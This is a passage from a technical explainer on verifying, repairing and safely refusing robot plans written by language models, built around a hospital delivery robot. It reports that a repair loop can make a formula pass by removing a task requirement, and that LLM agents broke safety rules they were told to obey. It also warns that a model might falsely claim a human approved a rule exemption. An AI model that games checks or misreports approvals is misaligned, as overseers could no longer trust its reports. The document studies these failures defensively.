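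On 50 driving instructions, only one initial translation passed the check. The loop produced 36 formulas, after an average of six iterations. All 36 complied with the rule, because the system outputs only formulas that pass. The loop produced nothing for the other 14 instructions, partly because of software crashes and partly because the rule made some tasks impossible. Li and colleagues judged 88% of the outputs consistent with the original instructions.

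The worked example shows how a repair can remove a requirement from a task. The first formula required the car to drive straight for 200 metres at some point. The final formula requires the car either to do this at some point or never to do it, which is true of every journey. The formula passes the check, but a planner that used it could leave out the first leg of the trip.

A conventional program can guarantee inclusion more simply, by joining the task and the rules with "and". For the delivery robot, F delivered fails the check by itself because some traces deliver the medicine but break rule 1. Combining F delivered with both rules gives a formula that passes automatically and keeps the whole task. The program must then check that at least one trace satisfies the combined formula, since a contradiction also passes an inclusion check. The task needs to be rewritten only if it conflicts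 with a rule, and then a person should decide what to give up.

### Removing unsafe actions as the model writes

A filter can also block unsafe actions before they enter the plan. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and picking one. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden continuations to zero, so the model must pick another. The prompt does not change, and the model receives no explanation of why a continuation was blocked.

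*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) first obtains a formula by voting. A language model paraphrases the instruction 20 times, and a second model translates each paraphrase into LTL 10 times. Software groups the 200 formulas by logical equivalence and takes one from the largest group. Voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% for drone flights and from 87.4% to 95.2% for moving blocks on a table.

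The planner then writes one action at a time, and software feeds each action to the formula's automaton. If the automaton can no longer reach an accepting state, the software removes that action and the planner chooses again. In one example, the model gives landmark A a probability of 0.75, landmark B 0.19 and landmark D 0.04. The rules forbid visiting A first, so the software sets its probability to zero. Dividing the others by the remaining 0.25 gives B 0.76 and D 0.16.

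Wu, Xiong and colleagues also trained their planner on safe, fast example plans and compared it with the Safety Chip, which re-prompts after each blocked action. The tasks had one to five constraints.

| Method | Drone: safe plans | Drone: planning time | Table: safe plans | Table: planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Chip | 84.4% | 28.1 s | 73.2% | 52.3 s |
| Brute-force search | 84.6% | 140.7 s | 74.0% | 138.5 s |
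| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 2.9 s | 69.6% | 3.5 s |
| SELP without training on plans | 77.8% | 10.1 s | 81.4% | 11.9 s |
| Full SELP | 95.2% | 6.4 s | 93.6% | 7.6 s |

Constrained decoding added 14 points for drones and 24 for the table. The comparison with re-prompting is less clear, because the Safety Chip used GPT-4 without fine-tuning, while SELP used a small Llama 2 model fine-tuned on about 30,000 or more plans in each domain. Without fine-tuning, SELP did worse than the Safety Chip on drones. The brute-force search timed out after 300 seconds. It did not estimate which states were closer to the goal, so its failures are weak evidence about modern planners.

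Suppose this filter had been running while the model wrote plan A, and that after "pick up" the model gave "go to laundry" a probability of 0.6, "go to hall" 0.3 and "go to dock" 0.1. SELP's filter tests only the formula's automaton. The automaton can still reach an accepting state after the robot enters the laundry, so the filter would allow the move even though the laundry is a trap.

A filter that also includes the robot's possible actions removes "go to laundry" straight after "pick up". The probabilities of the hall and the dock then rise to 0.75 and 0.25. A delivery is still possible from either place. If the model chooses the hall, then the ward, then the handover, it has written plan D. This stronger filter needs the same complete action model as a planner because it relies on the backward search from successful deliveries.

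*Meta-Ctrl* (2026) gives the model some foresight by using a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model of text, to estimate how likely each next token is to lead to a plan that meets the constraint. The estimate is zero whenever no continuation can meet the constraint, so the guarantee that the plan will meet it holds even if the other estimates are poor. With this method, the small open model Llama 3 8B beat every entry on a leaderboard for VirtualHome action sequences, though the rivals the paper names, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, date from 2024.

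Constrained decoding requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not offer in a usable form. It can also push the model towards awkward plans. SELP's drone flights took 7.6% longer with the filter than without it.

### Changing only the route

When a plan has the right stops but takes a dangerous route between them, an algorithm can change only the route. GARV, a method by Das and colleagues for exposing hidden movements, has a mode that does this. It discards every combination of location, monitor state and plan step in which the robot has broken a rule. It then runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, on what remains to find the route with the lowest total weight that performs the plan's high-level actions in their original order.

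Das and colleagues tested this on 30 artificial maps with 25, 49 or 100 regions, placing a forbidden region on the shortest route in each. They ran each map three times, allowing routes zero, two or four moves longer than the shortest. The search found a safe route in 72 of the 90 runs. In the other 18, no safe route existed within the permitted length. On the largest maps, allowing four extra moves made all of them solvable, up from six in ten, and the median search took about two milliseconds.

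A simpler method, which deletes the forbidden region from the map and finds the shortest path, gave the same results in all 90 runs. Tracking the monitor's state matters only for rules that depend on earlier events. In one of Das and colleagues' smaller cases, the robot may enter a region only after visiting a checkpoint. Deleting the region would make the task impossible, but their search finds a safe route of three moves. Rule 1 depends on earlier events in the same way.

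This method finds no safe route when applied directly to plan A, because it treats "go to laundry" as a required stop. Software first has to delete stops where the robot only passes through, which leaves four actions: go to the pharmacy, pick up, go to the ward, and hand over. Two routes of equal length lead from the pharmacy to the ward. The one through the laundry breaks rule 1, so the search returns the one through the hall, and the plan becomes plan D. Deleting stops risks removing part of the task, as it would if the nurse had asked the robot to make an appearance in the laundry.

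The new route is safe only if the navigation software follows it.

RoboGuard, the system that supplied safety rules in Das and colleagues' tests, makes a similar correction. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes how RoboGuard computes a plan that follows the language model's proposal as far as the safety rules allow. A theorem guarantees that the result is safe whatever the model proposed, but not that the robot completes its task. For plan A, the guarantee would hold even if the robot stopped in the laundry with the medicine.

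### Training the model on the checker's verdicts

Designers can also use the checker to train a model that makes fewer mistakes before the robot enters service. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini for several short robot programs per task. They used software to convert each program into an automaton and a model checker to test it against the safety rules. They then trained the model to imitate the programs that passed, without labeling examples by hand.

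The checker catches mistakes that a few trial runs could miss. For example, one program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without looking again. The counterexample was a second pedestrian who arrived after the robot had stopped. A program that passed the check looked for pedestrians in a loop.

With 100 training examples, the share of programs that met each driving rule rose to nearly 100%. The improvement averaged 30% on tasks for two other robots, though this test covered only two tasks with 20 programs each. Putting one good example in the prompt worked about as well as training on the original driving tasks, so a designer should try that first. The rules covered only safety, so a program that did nothing would have passed them and could have entered the training set. The filter should therefore test the goal too.

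Later work found much less transfer. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a small model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 tasks from ten planning domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks in those domains and for none in two domains it had not seen. They then trained a version with rewards from a plan validator:

| Validator's result | Reward |
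|---|---|
| Valid plan that reaches the goal | +1.0 |
| Plan the robot can carry out, but which misses the goal | +0.1 |
| Unreadable plan or other failure | 0 |
| Plan with an unmet precondition | −0.1 |

Training with rewards reached its best results in about half as many passes through the data, but the model still solved nothing in the unseen domains. Oddly, an unreadable plan scores better than a readable one with an unmet precondition. The choice of rewards may have affected the results, as may the model's size.

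SELP's results fall between these two. When Wu, Xiong and colleagues trained the planner on drone flights and tested it on tabletop tasks, 87.2% of plans were safe, compared with 81.4% without any training on plans. Both versions used constrained decoding, so training accounts for only about six percentage points.

The same approach can improve translation. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* uses a planner's verdicts to train models that write planning problems. If the designer can't change the model's weights, the verdicts can guide changes to its prompt instead, as in *LAD-VF*. Plans still need to be checked before the robot moves, because even a trained model can write an unsafe one.

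### Choosing a method

The delivery robot has a complete action model and only 40 combinations to search, so a planner should write its plans and the language model should translate the nurse's request into a goal. Other robots will need the work divided differently. In the table below, a search counts as small if a planner reliably finishes within the time the robot can wait.

| Complete action model? | Can the system enforce routes? | Size of search | Informal part of the task | First choice |
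|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Small | None | Planner |
| Yes | Yes | Small | The wording of the request | Language model translates, planner solves |
| Yes | Yes | Small | The choice of stops | Language model chooses the stops, route search connects them |
| Yes | No | Small | None, or only the wording | Planner that allows for every route the navigation software may take |
| Yes | Either | Large | Little | Planner and repair loop in parallel, with a check on both results |
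| Yes | Either | Large | Much | Constrained decoding if the model's probabilities are available, otherwise re-prompting |
| No, only a check of finished plans | Either | Unknown | Any amount | Re-prompting or fresh attempts |

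## Deciding that repair has failed and refusing safely

Some requests end without an acceptable plan, whichever method writes the plans. The nurse sees the same result each time, a robot that stays at its dock, but there are three possible reasons:

- The task is infeasible, which means that no plan in the given model meets the whole specification.
- An acceptable plan exists, but the language model did not find it.
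- The checker could not decide, perhaps because it ran out of time.

Running out of rounds shows only that the plans tried were unacceptable. After ten failed rounds, most of the delivery robot's 37,448 possible plans of up to five commands are still untested.

### Failed rounds on solvable tasks

Arya and colleagues measured how often a failed repair loop meant that the task was impossible. Their system first tries its stored rule lists, and it defers a run only if newly written ones fail too. In 180 grid-world runs, the system needed new rule lists 17 times. It obtained a passing list in 12 of those cases and deferred the other five runs. For each of the five deferred runs, a separate computation found that a strategy meeting the requirements existed.

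The system also deferred 13 of 36 Pac-Man games, in which the only requirement was a limit on the probability of being caught. An optimal strategy would have stayed within the limit in all 13. So every deferral in these tests was a failure to find a solution that existed, and a message that the task was impossible would have been false.

In the same tests, the full model for Pac-Man games of length 100 was too large to build, so it is unknown whether an acceptable strategy exists. Each PRISM check had a 15-minute limit, and a rule list whose check timed out counted as unverified. Counting it as unverified is the right default for deciding what to release, but the log should record "undecided", because a timeout is not evidence of a violation.

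A limit on the search can also make a solvable task look impossible. This happened on the maps where Das and colleagues found a safe route only after allowing a longer detour. After such a failure, the system can correctly report "no safe route within this length" but not "no safe route".

### What to do when the rounds run out

1. Stop the loop at the round budget or the time limit, and keep the robot where it is.
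2. If there is a complete action model, run a search that covers every state the robot can reach without breaking a rule. Give this search its own time limit.
3. If the search finds a plan, check it and use it. If the search covers every state without finding one, the task is infeasible. If time runs out first, the result is undecided.
4. For an infeasible task, work out which formulas conflict.
5. Refuse, ask a person for a decision, or fall back on something simpler, such as calling a porter.

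A search can sometimes prove that a solution exists without producing one the robot can use. PRISM, for example, exports a strategy only when there is a single requirement. Arya and colleagues could therefore compute a strategy directly as a fallback for Pac-Man, but not for the grid worlds, where a strategy must meet several requirements at once.

A small search should run before the first repair round. Otherwise, with three rounds of 20 seconds each, the nurse would wait a minute for a refusal that the search could justify in milliseconds.

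### The delivery with the hall closed

Suppose the hall is closed for cleaning. The robot can then use only the dock, pharmacy, laundry and ward, which form a line in that order. This leaves at most 32 combinations to search instead of 40. Starting from the dock and following every action that breaks no rule, the search reaches twelve combinations, and the medicine is undelivered in all of them.

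| State | Place | Carrying? | Rule 1 monitor | Allowed actions lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dock | No | Clear | 2 |
| 2 | Pharmacy | No | Clear | 1, 3, 8 |
| 3 | Laundry | No | Pending | 4, 6 |
| 4 | Laundry, after sanitising | No | Clear | 2, 5 |
| 5 | Ward | No | Clear | 3 |
| 6 | Pharmacy | No | Pending | 3, 7, 10 |
| 7 | Dock | No | Pending | 6 |
| 8 | Pharmacy | Yes | Clear | 9, 12 |
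| 9 | Dock | Yes | Clear | 8 |
| 10 | Pharmacy | Yes | Pending | 11, 12 |
| 11 | Dock | Yes | Pending | 10 |
| 12 | Laundry | Yes | Pending | 10 |

The table leaves out actions that change nothing, such as picking up the medicine twice. Every allowed action leads to a state already listed, so the search is complete. The robot must be in the ward while carrying the medicine to hand it over. The table contains no such state, so no plan of any length can deliver the medicine.

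The rules block three actions: "go to ward" in state 3, and both "go to ward" and "sanitise" in state 12, the laundry trap.

A checker that tests plans up to a fixed length can also prove that no plan works, if the limit is high enough. The shortest path to any state never visits a state twice, so with 32 states it has at most 31 actions, and one more action hands over the medicine. If no plan of up to 32 actions works, then no longer plan works either, but a checker that stops at five actions has not proved this.

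The proof relies on the map, so the system should look for a newer reading of the door or ask someone before it tells the nurse that the delivery is impossible.

### Finding the formulas that conflict

An explanation should name only the requirements that clash. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presents one of the first systems to do this for robots. (The first author is Vasumathi Raman, not the Raman who developed corrective re-prompting.) The system turns English instructions into temporal logic and builds a controller that meets them. If no such controller exists, it explains why. One of the test cases is a robot assistant in a hospital.

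*Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, a longer account by Lignos, Raman and colleagues, describes how the system finds a minimal core, which is a set of requirements that the robot cannot meet together but could if any one of them were dropped. In one method, the software removes the safety requirements one at a time and tests whether the robot can now reach the goal. If the robot can, the removed requirement belongs to the core and the software puts it back; otherwise, the software leaves it out permanently.

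Suppose the delivery robot also had a rule 3, never to return to the dock with the medicine.

| Rule removed | Can the robot now deliver? | Part of the core? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 3 | No | No |
| Rule 1 | Yes, with plan A | Yes |
| Rule 2 | Yes, with plan B | Yes |

The core consists of the goal, rule 1 and rule 2. The same test works for facts about the building. Plan D would succeed if the hall reopened, so the explanation should also include the hall's closure.

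Each line of this table needs a complete search, which can be slow for a large specification. Lignos and colleagues also use a faster method where it applies. They encode the first few steps of the task as a formula without temporal operators, and a general-purpose solver returns the parts of that formula that contradict each other.

Some cores include an instruction that seems irrelevant. In one of Lignos and colleagues' examples, a hospital robot must always keep its camera on, never use it in restricted areas, start in the restricted central hall, and avoid the lounge. The last instruction is part of the conflict because without it, the robot could switch the camera on while moving from the hall into the lounge, where cameras are allowed.

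A core describes one conflict, and there may be others. When the instructions were to carry meals to all the patient rooms and keep out of public rooms, the explanation covered only the first patient room. A user who fixes one conflict may therefore get a second refusal.

### Telling the person why

Lignos and colleagues record which sentence produced each formula. Their system can then put a core into words by quoting the user's instructions and adding the specific requirement it derived from each.

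Their system also separates tasks that no robot could do from tasks that the surroundings might prevent. If a user says "follow me" and "avoid the kitchen", the robot can obey both until the user walks into the kitchen. For such cases, the user plays a short game as the robot while the software controls the surroundings and shows how the task can fail. The user can then drop the restriction or add the assumption that they will stay out of the kitchen. In a test with 14 people, Lignos and colleagues found that the system interpreted commands with a 94% success rate. They did not test whether the explanations helped anyone correct an impossible task.

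*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of refusal with a language model. The model translates an operator's command into signal temporal logic. A filter then splits the formula into simpler parts and computes, for each part, the set of starting states from which the vehicle can satisfy it. If the vehicle's starting state lies outside at least one of these sets, the system rejects the mission and gives the infeasible parts to the language model, which explains the problem to the operator.

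In one test, a school bus had to reach three pick-up points between 8:30 and 9:00, but the only route to the third ran through a school zone that was closed until 9:00. Choi and colleagues asked three language models whether the mission was feasible. GPT-4o answered that it was, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 answered that it might be. The filter rejected all three translations. The test covers only one mission and the models are more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about how often current models miss an impossible task.

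In another test, Choi and colleagues changed a drone's mission so the drone had to be in two distant areas at once. The filter picked out exactly that part of the formula. The language model then told the operator that the areas were too far apart and suggested visiting them separately.

The filter may reject a mission that the vehicle could complete, because it replaces "stay out of the area until you reach the goal" with the stricter "always stay out of the area, and reach the goal". It may also accept an impossible mission, because it checks each part separately, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that two parts may each be feasible when the combination is not. In the closed hall example, the robot can deliver the medicine, obey rule 1 or obey rule 2, but not all three together, so a filter that tested the three formulas one by one would accept the task.

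For the delivery robot, software can fill in a template for each of the three endings.

| Ending | Message to the nurse |
|---|---|
| Infeasible | "The robot can't deliver the medicine while the hall is closed. The other route goes through the laundry, where it would have to sanitise, and it can't do that while carrying medicine." |
| Not found | "The robot found no acceptable plan in three attempts. One may exist. Please rephrase the request or call a porter." |
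| Undecided | "The safety check did not finish, so the robot has not started. Please call a porter if the delivery is urgent." |

Only the first message gives the nurse a reason to wait for the hall. After the second, waiting is pointless, but different wording might help.

An accurate reason may also reveal too much, for example that a patient is being treated in a certain corridor. *Failure Explanation in Privacy-Sensitive Contexts*, by Li, Siva and colleagues, describes a system for explaining a robot's navigation failures when privacy is a concern. The system recognises the setting and where people are, and its motion planner can prove that no acceptable path exists. The team tested it in a simulated medical environment.

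### Who may relax a rule

With the hall closed, deleting either rule would let the robot deliver the medicine, so it is especially important that the language model cannot edit the rules.

Models may also ignore rules they can't edit. Yang and colleagues ran three tests in which the safety constraints contradicted the task. The Safety Chip detected the contradiction and aborted without entering any unsafe state. The two comparison agents, one with the rules in its prompt and one that wrote programs for the robot, tried to complete the task anyway and broke the rules. Three tests with a 2023 model can't establish how often this happens, but they show that telling those agents to obey the rules was not enough to make them stop.

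The nurse can change the request, for example by asking for delivery after the cleaning. The people responsible for preventing a harm can relax the rule that guards against it. Infection-control staff might suspend rule 1 during an emergency, or a pharmacist might exempt a sealed bottle from rule 2, and plan B would then pass. The system should receive such decisions through a channel that the language model cannot write to, because the model could otherwise falsely report that the pharmacist had agreed. An exemption should expire after the delivery, and the new plan still needs a full check.

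Another option is to keep the rules and give the robot a new ability. *Physically-Feasible Repair of Reactive, Linear Temporal Logic-based, High-Level Tasks* (Pacheck and Kress-Gazit, 2022) presents a method that changes a robot's skills until an infeasible task becomes possible. One part of the software proposes a change in logical terms, and another tries to turn it into a physical movement. If the movement is impossible, that becomes a constraint on the next proposal. The user can limit which facts about the world a changed skill may affect. The method also accounts for what happens while a skill is running, such as a drink passing over electronics as the robot moves it across a table.

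The designer could add a skill that lets the delivery robot put the medicine on a shelf in the laundry and pick it up again after sanitising. This would satisfy rule 2 as written, since the robot would not be carrying anything while it sanitised. But the disinfectant might still reach the shelf and spoil the medicine. A pharmacist should approve the skill first, because the formula does not cover everything that the rule was meant to prevent.

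### Refusing after the robot has started

Before the robot moves, refusing is simple because the robot can stay at its dock. Once it is moving, stopping may break an obligation or create a hazard. In the ten-rule transcript, the Safety Chip's automaton blocked "stop" twice because the robot still had places to visit. If the doors to those places had been locked, the system would have forbidden the robot to stop and given it no way to continue.

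The specification therefore has to define an acceptable way to give up. For the delivery robot, the goal F delivered could become F(delivered ∨ returned), where "returned" means a staff member has taken the medicine back. The safety rules should still apply.

The designer then needs a fallback for every position in the plan, and should check all of them before the robot leaves. For plan D, which goes through the hall, they might be:

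| Where the robot is | What goes wrong | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, carrying nothing | The hall closes | Return to the dock |
| Pharmacy, with the medicine | The hall closes | Wait at the counter until the pharmacist takes the medicine |
| Hall, with the medicine | The ward door is locked | Return to the pharmacy and wait at the counter |
| Hall, with the medicine | Both doors are locked | Stop beside the wall, clear of beds and exits, and call staff |
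| Ward, with the medicine | Nobody can receive it | Wait at the nurses' station and call staff |

Several of these fallbacks depend on someone answering. If the pharmacy is empty at night, the medicine will get warm while the robot waits at the counter, so the designer needs a different fallback for night deliveries.

An abandoned trip can also affect the next one. Suppose the robot enters the laundry, abandons the trip, and returns to the dock without sanitising. If the next check starts the monitor in Clear, plan D passes and the robot carries any contamination from the laundry into the ward. The check has to start from the monitor's actual state, Pending. Plan D then fails, and the robot must go back and sanitise before it collects the medicine.

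### Switching to a fallback in time

A fallback helps only if the robot switches to it early enough. Runtime assurance is a method for deciding when to switch. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, applied it to drones, using three components:

- The advanced controller is fast and capable, but nobody has proved that it is safe.
- The safe controller is slower, and engineers have verified that it keeps the robot inside a safe region.
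- The decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller is in charge.

Let Δ be the time between checks. While the advanced controller is active, the decision module checks whether any commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. If so, it switches to the safe controller. Looking only Δ ahead would not be enough, because the robot could be at the edge of the region by the next check, leaving no time for the safe controller to act.

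The module switches back when the robot is in a smaller region where no commands could take it out of the safe region within 2Δ. The proof depends on which commands the advanced controller can issue, not on how it works, so it covers a controller that follows a language model's plan. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which describes a version for the Robot Operating System, recommends this approach for machine-learning components that are hard to verify in advance.

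The safe action depends on the robot. For a drone with a low battery, switching off the motors would cause a crash, so the fallback is to land. The module switches to landing when the worst possible drain over 2Δ would leave less charge than the drone needs to land from its maximum height. It returns control once the battery is above 85%.

On a short test course, the drone took 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, 14 seconds with switching, and 24 seconds with the safe controller alone. The advanced controller alone could collide with obstacles. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controllers took control and avoided a possible failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough. Desai and colleagues expect that a real-time operating system, which guarantees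 when each program runs, would prevent these crashes.

Suppose the delivery robot travels at up to one metre per second and the module checks its state every half second (Δ). The robot could cover a metre in 2Δ. To keep it out of the ward, the module has to switch to the fallback while the robot's distance from the door is still at least one metre plus its braking distance. A language model that takes several seconds to write a new plan is too slow, so the robot should switch to the fallback first and ask for a repair afterwards.

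### Measuring refusals

A success rate gives little information about refusals. The tasks in Yang and colleagues' VirtualHome tests, for example, were all achievable under the rules, so a system that never refused would have lost nothing there. To measure refusals, a designer needs a mix of feasible and infeasible tasks, labelled by a complete search, and three figures:

- Unsafe acceptances: the share of released plans that break the specification, according to a check that is independent of the loop.
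- Needless refusals: the share of feasible tasks that the system refuses.
- Time to refuse: the time from the request to the refusal, including the slowest cases.

Suppose a test has 150 feasible deliveries and 50 infeasible ones. The system releases 141 valid plans and refuses everything else. It needlessly refuses 9 of the 150 feasible deliveries, or 6%. None of the released plans is unsafe, but with only 141 of them, the true rate of unsafe acceptances could still be as high as 2.1% at 95% confidence. The designer should also check the reasons given for the 50 correct refusals, because a nurse who is given an incorrect reason may wait for a door that isn't the one blocking the delivery.

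*PowerFix* (Wang, Qiu and Lin, 2026) describes a system that repairs power converter designs after they fail engineering checks. A language model chooses among permitted repairs, and conventional software makes the edits on a copy of the design. The system keeps the edited version only if it passes every required check. Otherwise, it reports the rejection to the engineer with the evidence. The system cannot change the requirements, and the engineer makes the final decision.

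Wang and colleagues ran the system on 96 faulty designs with and without the separate validation of each edited copy.

| Version | Designs returned | Valid | Invalid | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77 | 77 | 0 | 19 |
| Without separate validation | 96 | 74 | 22 | 0 |

The success rate, which Wang and colleagues weighted by type of fault, fell by only 3.7 percentage points, from 72.7% to 69.0%. Someone who compared only those two numbers might conclude that the validation was hardly worth its cost. Without it, though, an engineer would have received 22 invalid designs presented as finished repairs. (All the checks were simulations, and nobody has yet built the repaired circuits.)

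Most of the 19 withheld designs were repairable. In a separate run with a larger set of options and three extra rounds of planning, the system repaired all but five of the same 96 designs, so at least 14 of the 19 had a valid repair that the first search missed. Withholding them was still right because the system had no valid design to offer, but the engineer should take a refusal to mean only that the search found no repair.
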